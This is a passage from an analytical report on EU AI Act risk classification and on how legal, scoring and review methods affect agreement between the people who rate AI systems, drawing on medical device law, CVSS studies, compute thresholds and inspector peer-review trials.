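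Cost is only part of the comparison. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires, which favours rules. But a simple rule can cover harmless cases and miss dangerous ones. The comparison also works best when everyone is trying to find the right answer, but a provider gains from a low-risk classification and knows its product better than any official.

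In the AI Act, the provision on profiling is fairly close to a rule, while "narrow procedural task" is a standard. The Act also has a way to turn experience into rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, the Commission may add to or modify the four conditions of the Article 6(3) filter if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that Annex III covers systems without significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Both changes depend on someone collecting evidence from individual cases.

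### How the AI Act handles a contested classification

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending regulation of July 2026, left most of the procedure unchanged. Its two important changes concern what providers register and which authority supervises them.

| Step | Who acts | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documented assessment, Article 6(4) | Provider | None |
| Registration, Article 49(2) | Provider | Duty kept, two items removed from the form |
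| Reclassification, Article 80 | National market surveillance authority | Text unchanged, but the Commission's AI Office now supervises some systems alone |
| Objections between countries, Articles 79 and 81 | Other authorities, then the Commission | None |
| Coordination, Articles 65 and 66 | AI Board | None |
| Final interpretation | Court of Justice | Direct review of the AI Office's new fines |

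Suppose the provider of the CV highlighter decides that its product only prepares a recruiter's assessment. After documenting its reasons, it must register the product in the EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this requirement for systems that rely on the filter, and KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, welcomed the proposal. European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations opposed it in *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They argued that authorities would not necessarily know which providers had exempted themselves, so the power to request a provider's assessment would be much less useful.

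The European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. It no longer includes a short summary of the provider's grounds or the list of countries where the system is available, both of which appear in a copy of the original annex (SpringLex, 2024). The entry still includes the system's intended purpose and the condition on which the provider relies. A researcher could find out that the highlighter's provider claims the system performs a "preparatory task", but not why the provider believes this. An authority can request the full reasoning, but the mandatory entry no longer shows whether the product is on sale in the authority's country.

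Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that a provider has wrongly used the filter must evaluate the system against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If the authority finds that the highlighter is high-risk, it sets a deadline for the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements.

The provider faces a fine if it misses that deadline, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. An honest provider that is overruled in a close case can therefore avoid a fine by correcting its classification in time. Intent is hard to prove, though, since the same document could record a sincere reading of a borderline case or an excuse.

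The provider must also correct every copy of the system it has made available in the EU. If one authority classifies the highlighter as high-risk and another would have accepted the exemption, the stricter classification applies throughout the EU unless someone challenges it.

If a provider refuses to comply, the authority can provisionally restrict or withdraw the product, and it notifies the Commission and the other countries. They have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether the measure was justified, and all countries must follow its decision.

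Article 80 does not cover every disagreement. It applies to a provider that accepts that Annex III covers its system but relies on the filter. The provider of the shift scheduler that uses only permits and stated availability might conclude that Annex III does not cover its product. It would then not register the product, and an authority would have to find it some other way and use its general powers. Article 80 also has no procedure for releasing an overcautious provider from the high-risk requirements if it wrongly classifies its system as high-risk. A provider can get advice before sale by joining a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised testing programme. Every EU country must have one running by 2 August 2027, but places are limited.

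### The AI Board, the AI Office and the Court

The AI Board has one representative from each EU country. It advises the Commission and the national authorities, helps them coordinate their practice, and can issue opinions and recommendations. The Commission also had to consult it on the classification guidelines. However, the Board cannot decide that the CV highlighter is high-risk. Its counterpart in data protection, the European Data Protection Board, can issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree about a cross-border case. Under the AI Act, the Commission has the equivalent power, but only after an authority has acted against a provider and another country or the Commission has objected.

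The 2026 amendment gives some systems a single supervisor, which avoids disagreement between countries. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, with exceptions that include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. It also supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

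Under this arrangement, if OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while French authorities would supervise an almost identical tool built on the same model by a small company in Lyon. Officials at different institutions could then classify very similar products, and the procedure for objections between countries was not designed to compare their decisions.

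A provider that disputes a national authority's decision normally has to sue in a national court to get a final interpretation from the Court of Justice. The national court can refer a question of interpretation to the Court of Justice and must do so if no further appeal is possible. Providers can challenge the AI Office's decisions directly in the EU's courts.

None of this has yet been tried on a filter case. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, the power to reclassify applies from 2 August 2026. The amendment did not postpone that date, but it did postpone Article 6, which contains the test the authority has to use. Authorities have therefore acquired the power more than a year before they can use it in practice.

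The Act has a separate procedure for models. A provider whose model exceeds the training compute threshold must notify the Commission, but it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument, or can designate a model on its own initiative after a warning from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Companies' own capability thresholds have no comparable procedure. When METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed one, nobody had the authority to decide whether METR or Anthropic was right.

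### What medical device law shows

The EU has classified medical devices by risk for more than thirty years. The current law, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) and 22 classification rules. Manufacturers classify their own devices, as providers do under the AI Act. But before a device above Class I is sold, a notified body (an independent organisation approved by national authorities) examines it and can dispute the class. Most Annex III systems under the AI Act get no such outside check, even when their providers classify them as high-risk.

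If the manufacturer and the notified body disagree about a device's class, the authority in the manufacturer's country decides. When the notified body is based in another country, the authority first consults its counterpart there. The deciding authority reports its decision to the Commission and to a coordination group of national experts. If an authority disputes the class of a product already on the market, it can order the manufacturer to correct the class, and the manufacturer can appeal to a national court. Any EU country can also ask the Commission to decide the class of a device or group of devices. The Commission consults the expert group and then makes a decision that binds everyone.

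Most doubtful cases don't reach that stage. Under the Helsinki procedure, an authority that is unsure how to classify a product describes it to the others, proposes an answer and asks for their views. The experts publish the answers they agree on in a manual of borderline cases. For example, the manual classifies a phone app that assesses moles as a medical device, but not an app that only manages pictures of moles. A developer can learn from these examples that the analysis an app performs matters more than the subject of the picture.

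Authorities kept adding cases to the manual, which had reached version 1.22 by May 2019. After the law changed, the experts began a new manual under the 2017 regulation. Its first edition appeared in September 2022, and further editions have followed. Some of the old reasoning still helps, but a precedent loses value when legislators rewrite the words it interprets. The EU has already rewritten the definition of "safety component" in the AI Act, before any authority could decide a case about it.

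A stricter rule can move a dispute without ending it, as with medical software. Under the old directive, most stand-alone medical software belonged to Class I, so manufacturers could put it on the market without a notified body. Rule 11 of the new regulation places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if those decisions "may cause" surgery or serious deterioration in health, and to III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration.

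As a result, many manufacturers needed a notified body for the first time, and there were too few of these bodies. Legislators extended the transition period to the end of 2028 for products that had moved up from Class I, subject to conditions. The new phrase "may cause" was also open to dispute. Almost any wrong diagnosis could conceivably cause death, so a literal reader could put most diagnostic software in Class III. In 2019 the expert group published guidance under which the class also depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information contributes to the decision. In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rule itself.

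In 2024, in a case brought by a competitor, a Hamburg appeal court held that a dermatology app belonged in a higher class than Class I, where its maker had placed it. Competitors have an interest in finding classifications that are too low, and they can reveal cases that an authority would have missed.

The medical device system supports the case for institutions because it has made some decisions consistent that would otherwise have varied. But the length of a manual only measures how many disputes the experts settled, and doesn't show how often two manufacturers would now choose the same class.

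### Slow decisions and missing cases

The Court of Justice's leading judgment on medical software shows how long a final answer can take. In June 2016 a French court asked whether a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations was a medical device. The Court ruled 18 months later, in December 2017, that it was, even though the program does not act on the patient's body. The earlier proceedings in France took additional time. If an authority reclassified the CV highlighter in early 2028 and a national court took a year to refer the case, a similar delay would put the answer in mid-2030. By then the provider might have replaced the product several times.

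Countries can also disagree in the meantime, even within a common market. In a 2013 case about vaginal capsules containing live bacteria, the Court of Justice accepted that one country could classify a product as a medicine although another had treated it as a medical device. That dispute was about which law applied rather than about a risk class. Under Article 80, the greater danger is probably inconsistency between similar products from different providers, because a decision about one provider's system does not directly bind other providers.

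The cases an authority hears are also unrepresentative. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle clear disputes and litigate close ones. If authorities reversed half of the classifications they examined, that would not mean half of all providers were wrong. A small number of cases would not show that raters agree either, because people may not have complained. Authorities could get a better estimate by drawing entries at random from the EU database and classifying the systems themselves. Article 80 allows them to use the database for checks, but these would miss providers who never registered.

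Defenders of this approach can reply that a single expensive decision helps many later providers. Suppose an authority and a provider spend €100,000 resolving the CV highlighter's class. If the published reasoning saves each later provider of a similar tool €4,000, the decision pays for itself after 25 tools, whereas the €2 million definition would need 500. The authority also has a real product to examine, so it does not have to imagine every variation in advance. The saving is smaller if later products differ in ways the authority did not consider.

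The reply works only if others can read the decisions. Article 80 requires an authority to tell the Commission and other countries about its results when a system is used beyond its borders, but not to publish them. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office must publish the main content of its decisions on the systems it oversees, including decisions to close a case without finding a breach. Those are useful because providers need examples of acceptable classifications as well as unacceptable ones. But national authorities will classify most recruitment tools from smaller companies, and unless they also publish their reasoning, the lawyer for the next CV highlighter will have to start again from the text of the Act and the guidelines.

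## The view that tiers should give way to scores, measurable limits or duties without tiers

Guidelines and courts can help raters choose a tier, but somebody still has to sort every system. Some critics of the AI Act and similar laws would instead score each system's risk in its actual setting, use a limit that anyone can measure, or attach duties to companies and outcomes so that nobody has to sort systems.

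### A risk score for each setting

In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the AI Act is less risk-based than it is said to be. Annex III lists typical uses, so a rater checks whether a system is on the list instead of assessing how much harm it is likely to do. Software that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of the sector that uses it, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. Healthcare software that does not count as a medical device can fall outside the high-risk tier even if it endangers patients. Ebers adds that legislators never explained how they chose the areas in Annex III and did not properly weigh the benefits of AI against its harms. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research.

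Ebers would keep the tiers and have the Commission revise them using better evidence. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) go further and would let any use on the Act's lists fall into any of the four tiers, so the same system could be minimal-risk in one setting and prohibited in another.

Their model borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An assessor considers four factors: hazards (such as biased training data), exposure (the people and rights the system could affect), vulnerability (such as poverty or poor health) and existing responses (such as data protection law). These factors can make each other worse. For example, biased data is more dangerous in an opaque system because the errors are hard to spot. The assessor uses the factors to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, then reads the tier from a risk matrix.

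| Severity of harm | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Major** | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Serious** | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Moderate** | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| **Light** | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| **Negligible** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

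A second step checks whether the tier is proportionate, using a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

weight = (I × A) / (C × B)

I is how much the tier's restrictions interfere with the good the system is meant to do, and A is how important that good is in general. C is how important it is to protect a competing value in this case, and B is how important that value is in general. Each gets a score of 1, 2, 4 or 16. The tier is acceptable if the result is between 1 and 4.

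Novelli and colleagues apply this to software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A ban scores 16 for interference, and public safety scores 4 for importance. The competing principle, that courts should punish people only for their own guilt, scores 4 for both interference and importance. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, so the ban just passes. If an assessor lowers either score for the competing principle to 2, the result is 8 and the ban fails.

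The best argument for this approach is that it accounts for facts that a list of uses leaves out. An employer who uses the CV highlighter on ten applications creates less risk than one who uses it on ten thousand and never reads the unhighlighted text. Separate scores would also show why two raters disagree. If one scores the hazard higher and the other thinks existing safeguards are stronger, they know what to discuss.

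Novelli and colleagues did not test whether two assessors would reach the same result. They acknowledge that someone else might fill in the matrix differently, for example by rating a moderate harm with a 20–40% likelihood as high-risk. They want the Commission to set the main risk factors and the general importance of each value. This would leave less room for disagreement, but national authorities would still have to judge each case.

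### The same data, different scores

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each mean several things.

Suppose a recruitment tool seriously harms one applicant in 100,000 and processes a million applications a year. The probability of serious harm is 0.001% per application, but the probability that the tool seriously harms at least one person in a year is over 99.99%. In the matrix above, a serious harm is minimal-risk at the first probability and unacceptable at the second. Two raters who agree on all the facts could therefore put the tool at opposite ends of the scale.

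Raters must also choose how to treat missing data. If a provider has records of 10,000 uses and no harm, one rater may put the probability of harm at zero. A more cautious rater may use the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 0.03%, or up to 300 harms in a million uses. Under the first method, a provider can also get a lower estimate by not looking for harm. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking" and warn that it could lead providers to classify their systems too low.

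Severity is even harder to measure, because harms to different rights have no common unit. The Commission said in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. An EU court once awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad, but it is hard to imagine pricing damage to democracy in the same way. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity without giving them exact values. Ebers doubts that even a sliding scale suits fundamental rights, since an act either violates them or doesn't. That is a problem for both risk scores and the Act.

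### What happened when security experts scored the same flaws twice

Computer security offers some evidence about how consistently people score risks. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An evaluator answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, and a public formula converts the answers into a score. Each score falls into one of five levels, from "none" to "critical". Many companies use the scores to help decide which flaws to fix first.

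Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users, focusing on three questions that experienced users had found difficult. They randomly assigned participants to two groups, and each participant scored four flaws from written descriptions.

One of these asks whether a flaw in one component can affect others. For each of the five flaws examined, about 60% of raters gave one answer and 40% the other. At that split, two randomly chosen raters would agree about 52% of the time. One participant compared asking ten people for their opinion to tossing a coin ten times.

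Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had scored before and scored two new ones. Of the 59, 68% gave at least one of the rescored flaws a different severity level.

| Flaw | Repeat ratings | Same level | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a web page | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server that reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
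| Missing protection against theft of browser cookies | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| **All** | **118** | **67** | **24** | **27** |

43% of the repeat ratings were at a different level from the first. The changes went in both directions, so the raters had not simply become stricter. Much of the disagreement between raters may therefore come from individual raters being inconsistent. None of the studies of the AI Act's tiers gave raters the same system twice, so nobody knows whether ratings under the Act have the same problem.

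People who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, but those who consulted the official documentation while scoring were. About 30% of participants had never read the documentation. One admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score, because the formula's result seemed too high for a trivial flaw. That participant may have been right about the flaw, but a provider could manipulate its answers in the same way to avoid regulation.

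The study probably overstates how inconsistent CVSS is in general, since the researchers chose difficult questions and the participants were volunteers. However, Wunder and colleagues also cite a 2015 survey in which most of the flaws were randomly selected and 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US national database. Most participants in the newer study still found CVSS useful.

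An AI risk score could well be less consistent than a CVSS score. CVSS users choose from two to four fixed answers to mostly technical questions, whereas users of the model by Novelli and colleagues must also judge how much a system threatens equality or the right to a fair trial. But CVSS users typically spend five minutes on a rating, and a company would presumably spend longer on a decision with legal consequences.

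Small differences in scores would matter less if duties increased gradually with the score. But both CVSS and the AI model divide their results into levels. Two assessors who put the likelihood of a moderate harm at 39% and 41% nearly agree, yet the matrix classifies the system as limited-risk for one and high-risk for the other.

### How a risk matrix gets the order wrong

Raters who agree on every estimate can still get a bad answer from a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) proved that a matrix can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one. This happens because each cell covers a range of probabilities and severities, so it contains risks of very different sizes.

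The matrix for the AI Act has this problem. Suppose a major harm is ten times as bad as a light one. A 15% chance of the major harm then has an expected harm of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, and a 65% chance of the light harm has an expected harm of 0.65 × 1 = 0.65. The first risk is more than twice as large, but the matrix rates it as limited and the second as high.

The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains a more surprising part of Cox's argument, that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when the worst harms are also the least likely. A simple matrix might score probability and severity from 0 to 1, and rate a risk "low" if both are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. A risk with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 has a size (probability times severity) of 0.14 and gets "low". A risk with probability 0.1 and severity 0.65 has a size of 0.065 but gets "medium". If every risk's probability and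 severity add up to 0.75, as they do here, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one. A company that used the matrix to choose between a "medium" and a "low" risk would then always deal with the smaller one first, whereas a coin toss would pick the larger one half the time.

Cox's proof treats the size of a risk as probability multiplied by severity. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act puts severity first, since it bans some practices however unlikely the harm is. A ranking that departs from multiplication is therefore not necessarily a mistake. But if severity comes first, this matrix looks worse, because it ranks an unlikely major harm below a likely light one. An assessor could avoid the problem by multiplying the estimates directly instead of using the matrix, though raters would still have to agree on the estimates.

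### A limit on training compute

The AI Act already uses a measurable limit for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (basic calculations such as multiplications). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

Engineers often estimate this figure with a simple formula:

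training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the limit. Training one with 70 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it. An engineer's estimate could be off by 50% and still put each model on the same side of the limit. Raters have no similar calculation for checking a verbal threshold such as "fully automate the work" of a researcher.

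*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes compute as relatively easy to define, measure and verify. Compute also correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. Because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a high compute limit automatically exempts small developers.

People are more likely to disagree about models near the limit, because they can count compute differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for the final training run, 0.8 × 10²⁴ to generate data and 0.5 × 10²⁴ on failed runs. The total is 0.9 × 10²⁵ if only the final run counts, but 1.03 × 10²⁵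 if everything does. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting discarded work, because developers could otherwise hide much of a model's development from regulators. A clear accounting rule could settle most of these questions, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a rule will be hard to keep up to date.

The larger problem is that training compute can be measured reliably without being a valid measure of danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when given more computing power to work through a question. That power is used after training, so a limit on training compute doesn't count it. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly fell short of the 10²⁶ operations specified in a California bill that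 year. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute worked well as a guide when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. Regulators could then roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources its developer used.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. The limit can still be useful if regulators use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. A false alarm then leads to some unnecessary testing and paperwork, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below the limit.

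To rebut the presumption, a provider has to show that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. Raters who agree perfectly about the compute may still disagree about whether the model poses that risk, so the compute figure only determines who has to make the argument.

The Commission can change the limit without a new law and can add other indicators. Ebers wants it to use that power to add benchmarks, and considers the present figure a political compromise that France and Germany pushed for to protect two European start-ups. Benchmarks would measure capability more directly, but they would bring back some of the disagreement that compute avoids. Regulators would also have to specify how to run each test, since Claude Opus 4.6's result on one of Anthropic's tests more than doubled with a different set of tools. Legislators instead added a minimum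 training cost of $100 million to the Californian bill, which exempts models that have become cheap to train, even if they are dangerous.

### Duties for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power, instead of using models to decide who has to follow the rules. They estimate that only five to ten firms in the United States develop models at the frontier. US law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

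This approach should produce high agreement about which companies are covered. If the limit were $1 billion a year and a company spent $10 billion, accountants could disagree about many expenses without changing whether the company was covered. The company would also have duties before it finished a model, which matters because dangerous abilities may first appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. The rules could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

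A spending limit can still miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. It is also not meant to replace Annex III. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces. The company that makes the CV highlighter may be tiny, and the risk to job applicants depends little on its research budget.

For systems like that, critics of the AI Act mostly propose fixes. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, interviewed companies and civil society groups and held a workshop with 15 participants. Companies generally supported the Act's risk-based approach but struggled to classify their systems, and several participants questioned fixed categories because many harms depend on context. Hacker and colleagues recommend more sector-specific rules, performance-based requirements, clearer liability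 and a separate law on AI at work. The July 2026 amendment kept the tiers. Under a separate law on AI at work, lawyers would still have to decide whether the CV highlighter was one of the hiring tools that law covered.

Liability law relies least on classification, because a court looks at a product after it has caused harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim doesn't have to show that the software belonged to a particular tier, but the court must decide whether it was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The directive compensates people for harms such as injury and damaged property, so it would not help an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool.

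### How much care is reasonable?

Even when it is clear which companies a law covers, somebody has to decide whether they have done enough. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million.

A well-known test in US negligence law compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and could prevent a $500 million disaster. If one expert thinks it lowers the probability of disaster by two percentage points, its expected benefit is $10 million and the company can reasonably do without it. If another thinks it lowers the probability by six points, the benefit is $30 million and the company should pay for it. The experts agree that the law applies to the company but disagree about what it requires.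 They must also still estimate probability and severity, as they would for a risk score.

Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring something easier to check. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, three US states have passed laws on the safety frameworks of frontier developers. Two inspectors should easily agree on whether a company has published one. But ARI complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. If one did, the inspectors would have to judge what is adequate, and they would probably disagree much more often.

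ARI also reports that the Trump administration has regularly blocked releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A government can block releases this way without tiers, but outsiders cannot check whether two officials would treat the same model alike.

The AI Act has a similar problem inside its high-risk tier, where providers must decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that a draft requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable, especially if authorities read it narrowly. They preferred a European Parliament version that referred to reasonableness and let providers weigh costs against benefits. But they wanted regulators to give detailed guidance or be directly involved, and the people affected by the systems to have a say, so that providers would not make these judgements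 alone.

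## What raises agreement between raters

Laws that use tiers, scores or a duty of reasonable care all require somebody to judge individual cases, so it matters whether training, review or better tools can make those judgements more consistent and more accurate. The Delft decision tree raised agreement on obvious cases but made people slightly worse at spotting the one high-risk case. Nobody has run a large trial of such methods for AI systems, and the best evidence comes from restaurant inspections.

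### Food inspectors in pairs

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial at the public health department of Seattle and King County. Ho and the department randomly assigned half of the food safety inspectors to 16 weeks of peer review, while the other half worked as before. One day a week, each inspector in the peer review group visited restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, but each recorded health code violations separately before they compared answers. In weekly meetings, the group discussed the parts of the code that had caused the most confusion, and the department developed guidance on them.

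The paired inspectors disagreed about 60% of the time, although both had seen the same kitchen on the same visit. Ho describes two inspectors who watched a restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and could not agree on whether it was a violation. In *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, Ho and Elias (2019) explain that the 60% refers to inspections in which the pair cited major items of the code differently, even when they agreed about the risks from the food. Two lawyers can likewise agree on what the CV highlighter does but disagree about which condition of the Article 6(3) filter it meets.

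The figure sounds worse than it is because each inspection involves many judgements. A pair that agreed on each of 20 items 95.5% of the time would still differ on at least one item in 60% of inspections. The figure is therefore not comparable with a rate of disagreement about a single risk tier.

To see whether peer review had a lasting effect, Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out independently. Peer review increased recorded violations by 17% to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the gap between lenient and strict inspectors narrowed, although Ho writes only that variability "appeared to decrease". Ho and Elias add that substantial differences remained.

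It is less clear whether the inspectors became more accurate, because the trial had no answer key, and a lenient inspector who copies a strict one may just record more trivial faults. But some inspectors learned to find real hazards. One with 18 years' experience routinely asked deli managers to take meat slicers apart, and colleagues picked up the habit. A year earlier, a slicer that was clean on the outside but dirty on the inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak.

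A market surveillance authority could copy this method cheaply, because two officials can classify a system from the same documents without travelling. However, that would make only officials more consistent. Providers make most classifications under the AI Act, and their lawyers are unlikely to show confidential documentation to lawyers at other companies.

King County's later experience also suggests that raters can become less consistent when their judgements have bigger consequences. When the county began showing customers restaurant ratings, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations. Independent inspectors, whose findings the restaurants never saw, found no appreciable change in hazards, so the county's inspectors had apparently become more lenient.

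The county partly corrected for differences in how strict inspectors were by rating each restaurant against others in the same postal area, since inspectors mostly work by area. An AI authority couldn't do the same, because a system's legal class doesn't depend on how it compares with other systems the same official reviews.

### A review programme that had no effect

For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over disability benefits, had a team of full-time lawyers check a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used the random selection to compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often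 veterans appealed or how often the decisions were reversed.

SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford institute where Ho works, explains why. The Board used the reviews to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, which was 91% to 95%. Finding more errors would have lowered that rate, and the reviewers counted errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Appealed decisions are probably worse than average, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with 95% accuracy. GAO, the US government's audit office, later found that the Board still had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

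The study measured errors rather than agreement between judges, but a review that hardly changes outcomes is unlikely to have made judges more consistent. The reviewers started from a judge's draft and asked whether it was acceptable, whereas the King County inspectors recorded their own answers before seeing anyone else's. An authority that reads a provider's reasons for using the Article 6(3) filter is in the same position as the Board's reviewers, although it has no accuracy rate of its own to protect.

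Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, reviewed the evidence on how to make officials more consistent and found few rigorous studies. King County's study was the only randomised trial of peer review in a government agency. Ongoing measures such as peer review and monitoring seemed to work better than audits and appeals after the fact. This is some evidence against the view that institutions should settle hard cases one at a time. But an appeal can correct an individual injustice or set a precedent, and a study of average quality may not measure either benefit.

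Ho and Sherman's review offers some evidence that clearer rules help. Studies of criminal sentencing suggest that rules can reduce differences between judges. But the review also cites evidence that overly complex rules can increase differences between officials. The model food code in the United States is nearly 800 pages long, and King County's inspectors still disagreed about raw eggs.

### Two raters and a third for splits

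A common method in research is to have two people rate every case independently and ask a third to decide when they differ. Suppose each rater classifies 90% of AI systems correctly and their errors are independent. The first two will both be right about 81% of the systems and both be wrong about 1%. The third rater decides the remaining 18% and gets nine in ten of them right. The final accuracy is

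0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.972

or about 97%, for an average of 2.18 ratings per system. Agreement rises as well. Two individuals would agree on 82% of systems, but two separate panels using this method would agree on about 95%.

Using a panel raises agreement much less in borderline cases. The security experts who scored software flaws split about 60 to 40 on one question. A panel of three drawn from them would give the more popular answer 65% of the time, and two such panels would agree 54% of the time, hardly more often than two individuals. Another panel could easily have given the provider of a borderline system the opposite answer. Panels should therefore publish their votes as well as their decisions, so that providers of similar systems know how close each decision was.

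Having two officials classify every system on the market would be expensive, but an authority could use a random sample to estimate how often its officials agree. If two officials independently classified 200 randomly chosen systems and agreed on 82% of them, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

### Calibration on shared cases

Calibration is meant to prevent disagreements rather than resolve them afterward. Raters classify the same practice cases separately, identify where they differ, agree on a rule for each difference, and test the rules on new cases. King County's weekly meetings worked roughly this way, as did the practice rounds of the four engineers and researchers who sorted the AI Act's requirements.

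Calibration should help most when some raters are consistently stricter than others. For example, in *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) recruited six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, and trained them on the AI Act. Three of the six then read each of 120 excerpts from technical documentation and scored, from 1 to 5, how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. All the systems were meant to be high-risk, so the experts judged compliance, not the risk tier.

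Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, just below the usual minimum of 0.667. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one who tended to score about 0.9 points lower than the others and one who tended to score about 0.6 points higher. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both experts' scores to avoid choosing raters after seeing the results. A calibration session might have corrected both tendencies. It would have helped less with the largest disagreement, in which three experts scored a credit scoring system's compliance with the risk management requirements 1, 5 and 5. A gap that wide probably reflects different readings of the document or the law.

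The sessions can also spread errors. If the most confident lawyer misreads "preparatory task", the others may adopt that reading and apply it consistently. New practice cases will not reveal the mistake unless someone outside the group, such as a court, has already decided some of them.

### Expert panels and deference

Expert panels often use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. An organiser then shows everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. They repeat this until the answers stop changing or reach an agreed level of consensus. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior lawyer does not have to contradict a senior one openly.

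People feel pressure to join the majority even when their answers are anonymous. In a Delphi study published in 1971, participants initially rated one item below average. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant then falsely told them that the group had rated it highly, and the participants raised their ratings to well above average.

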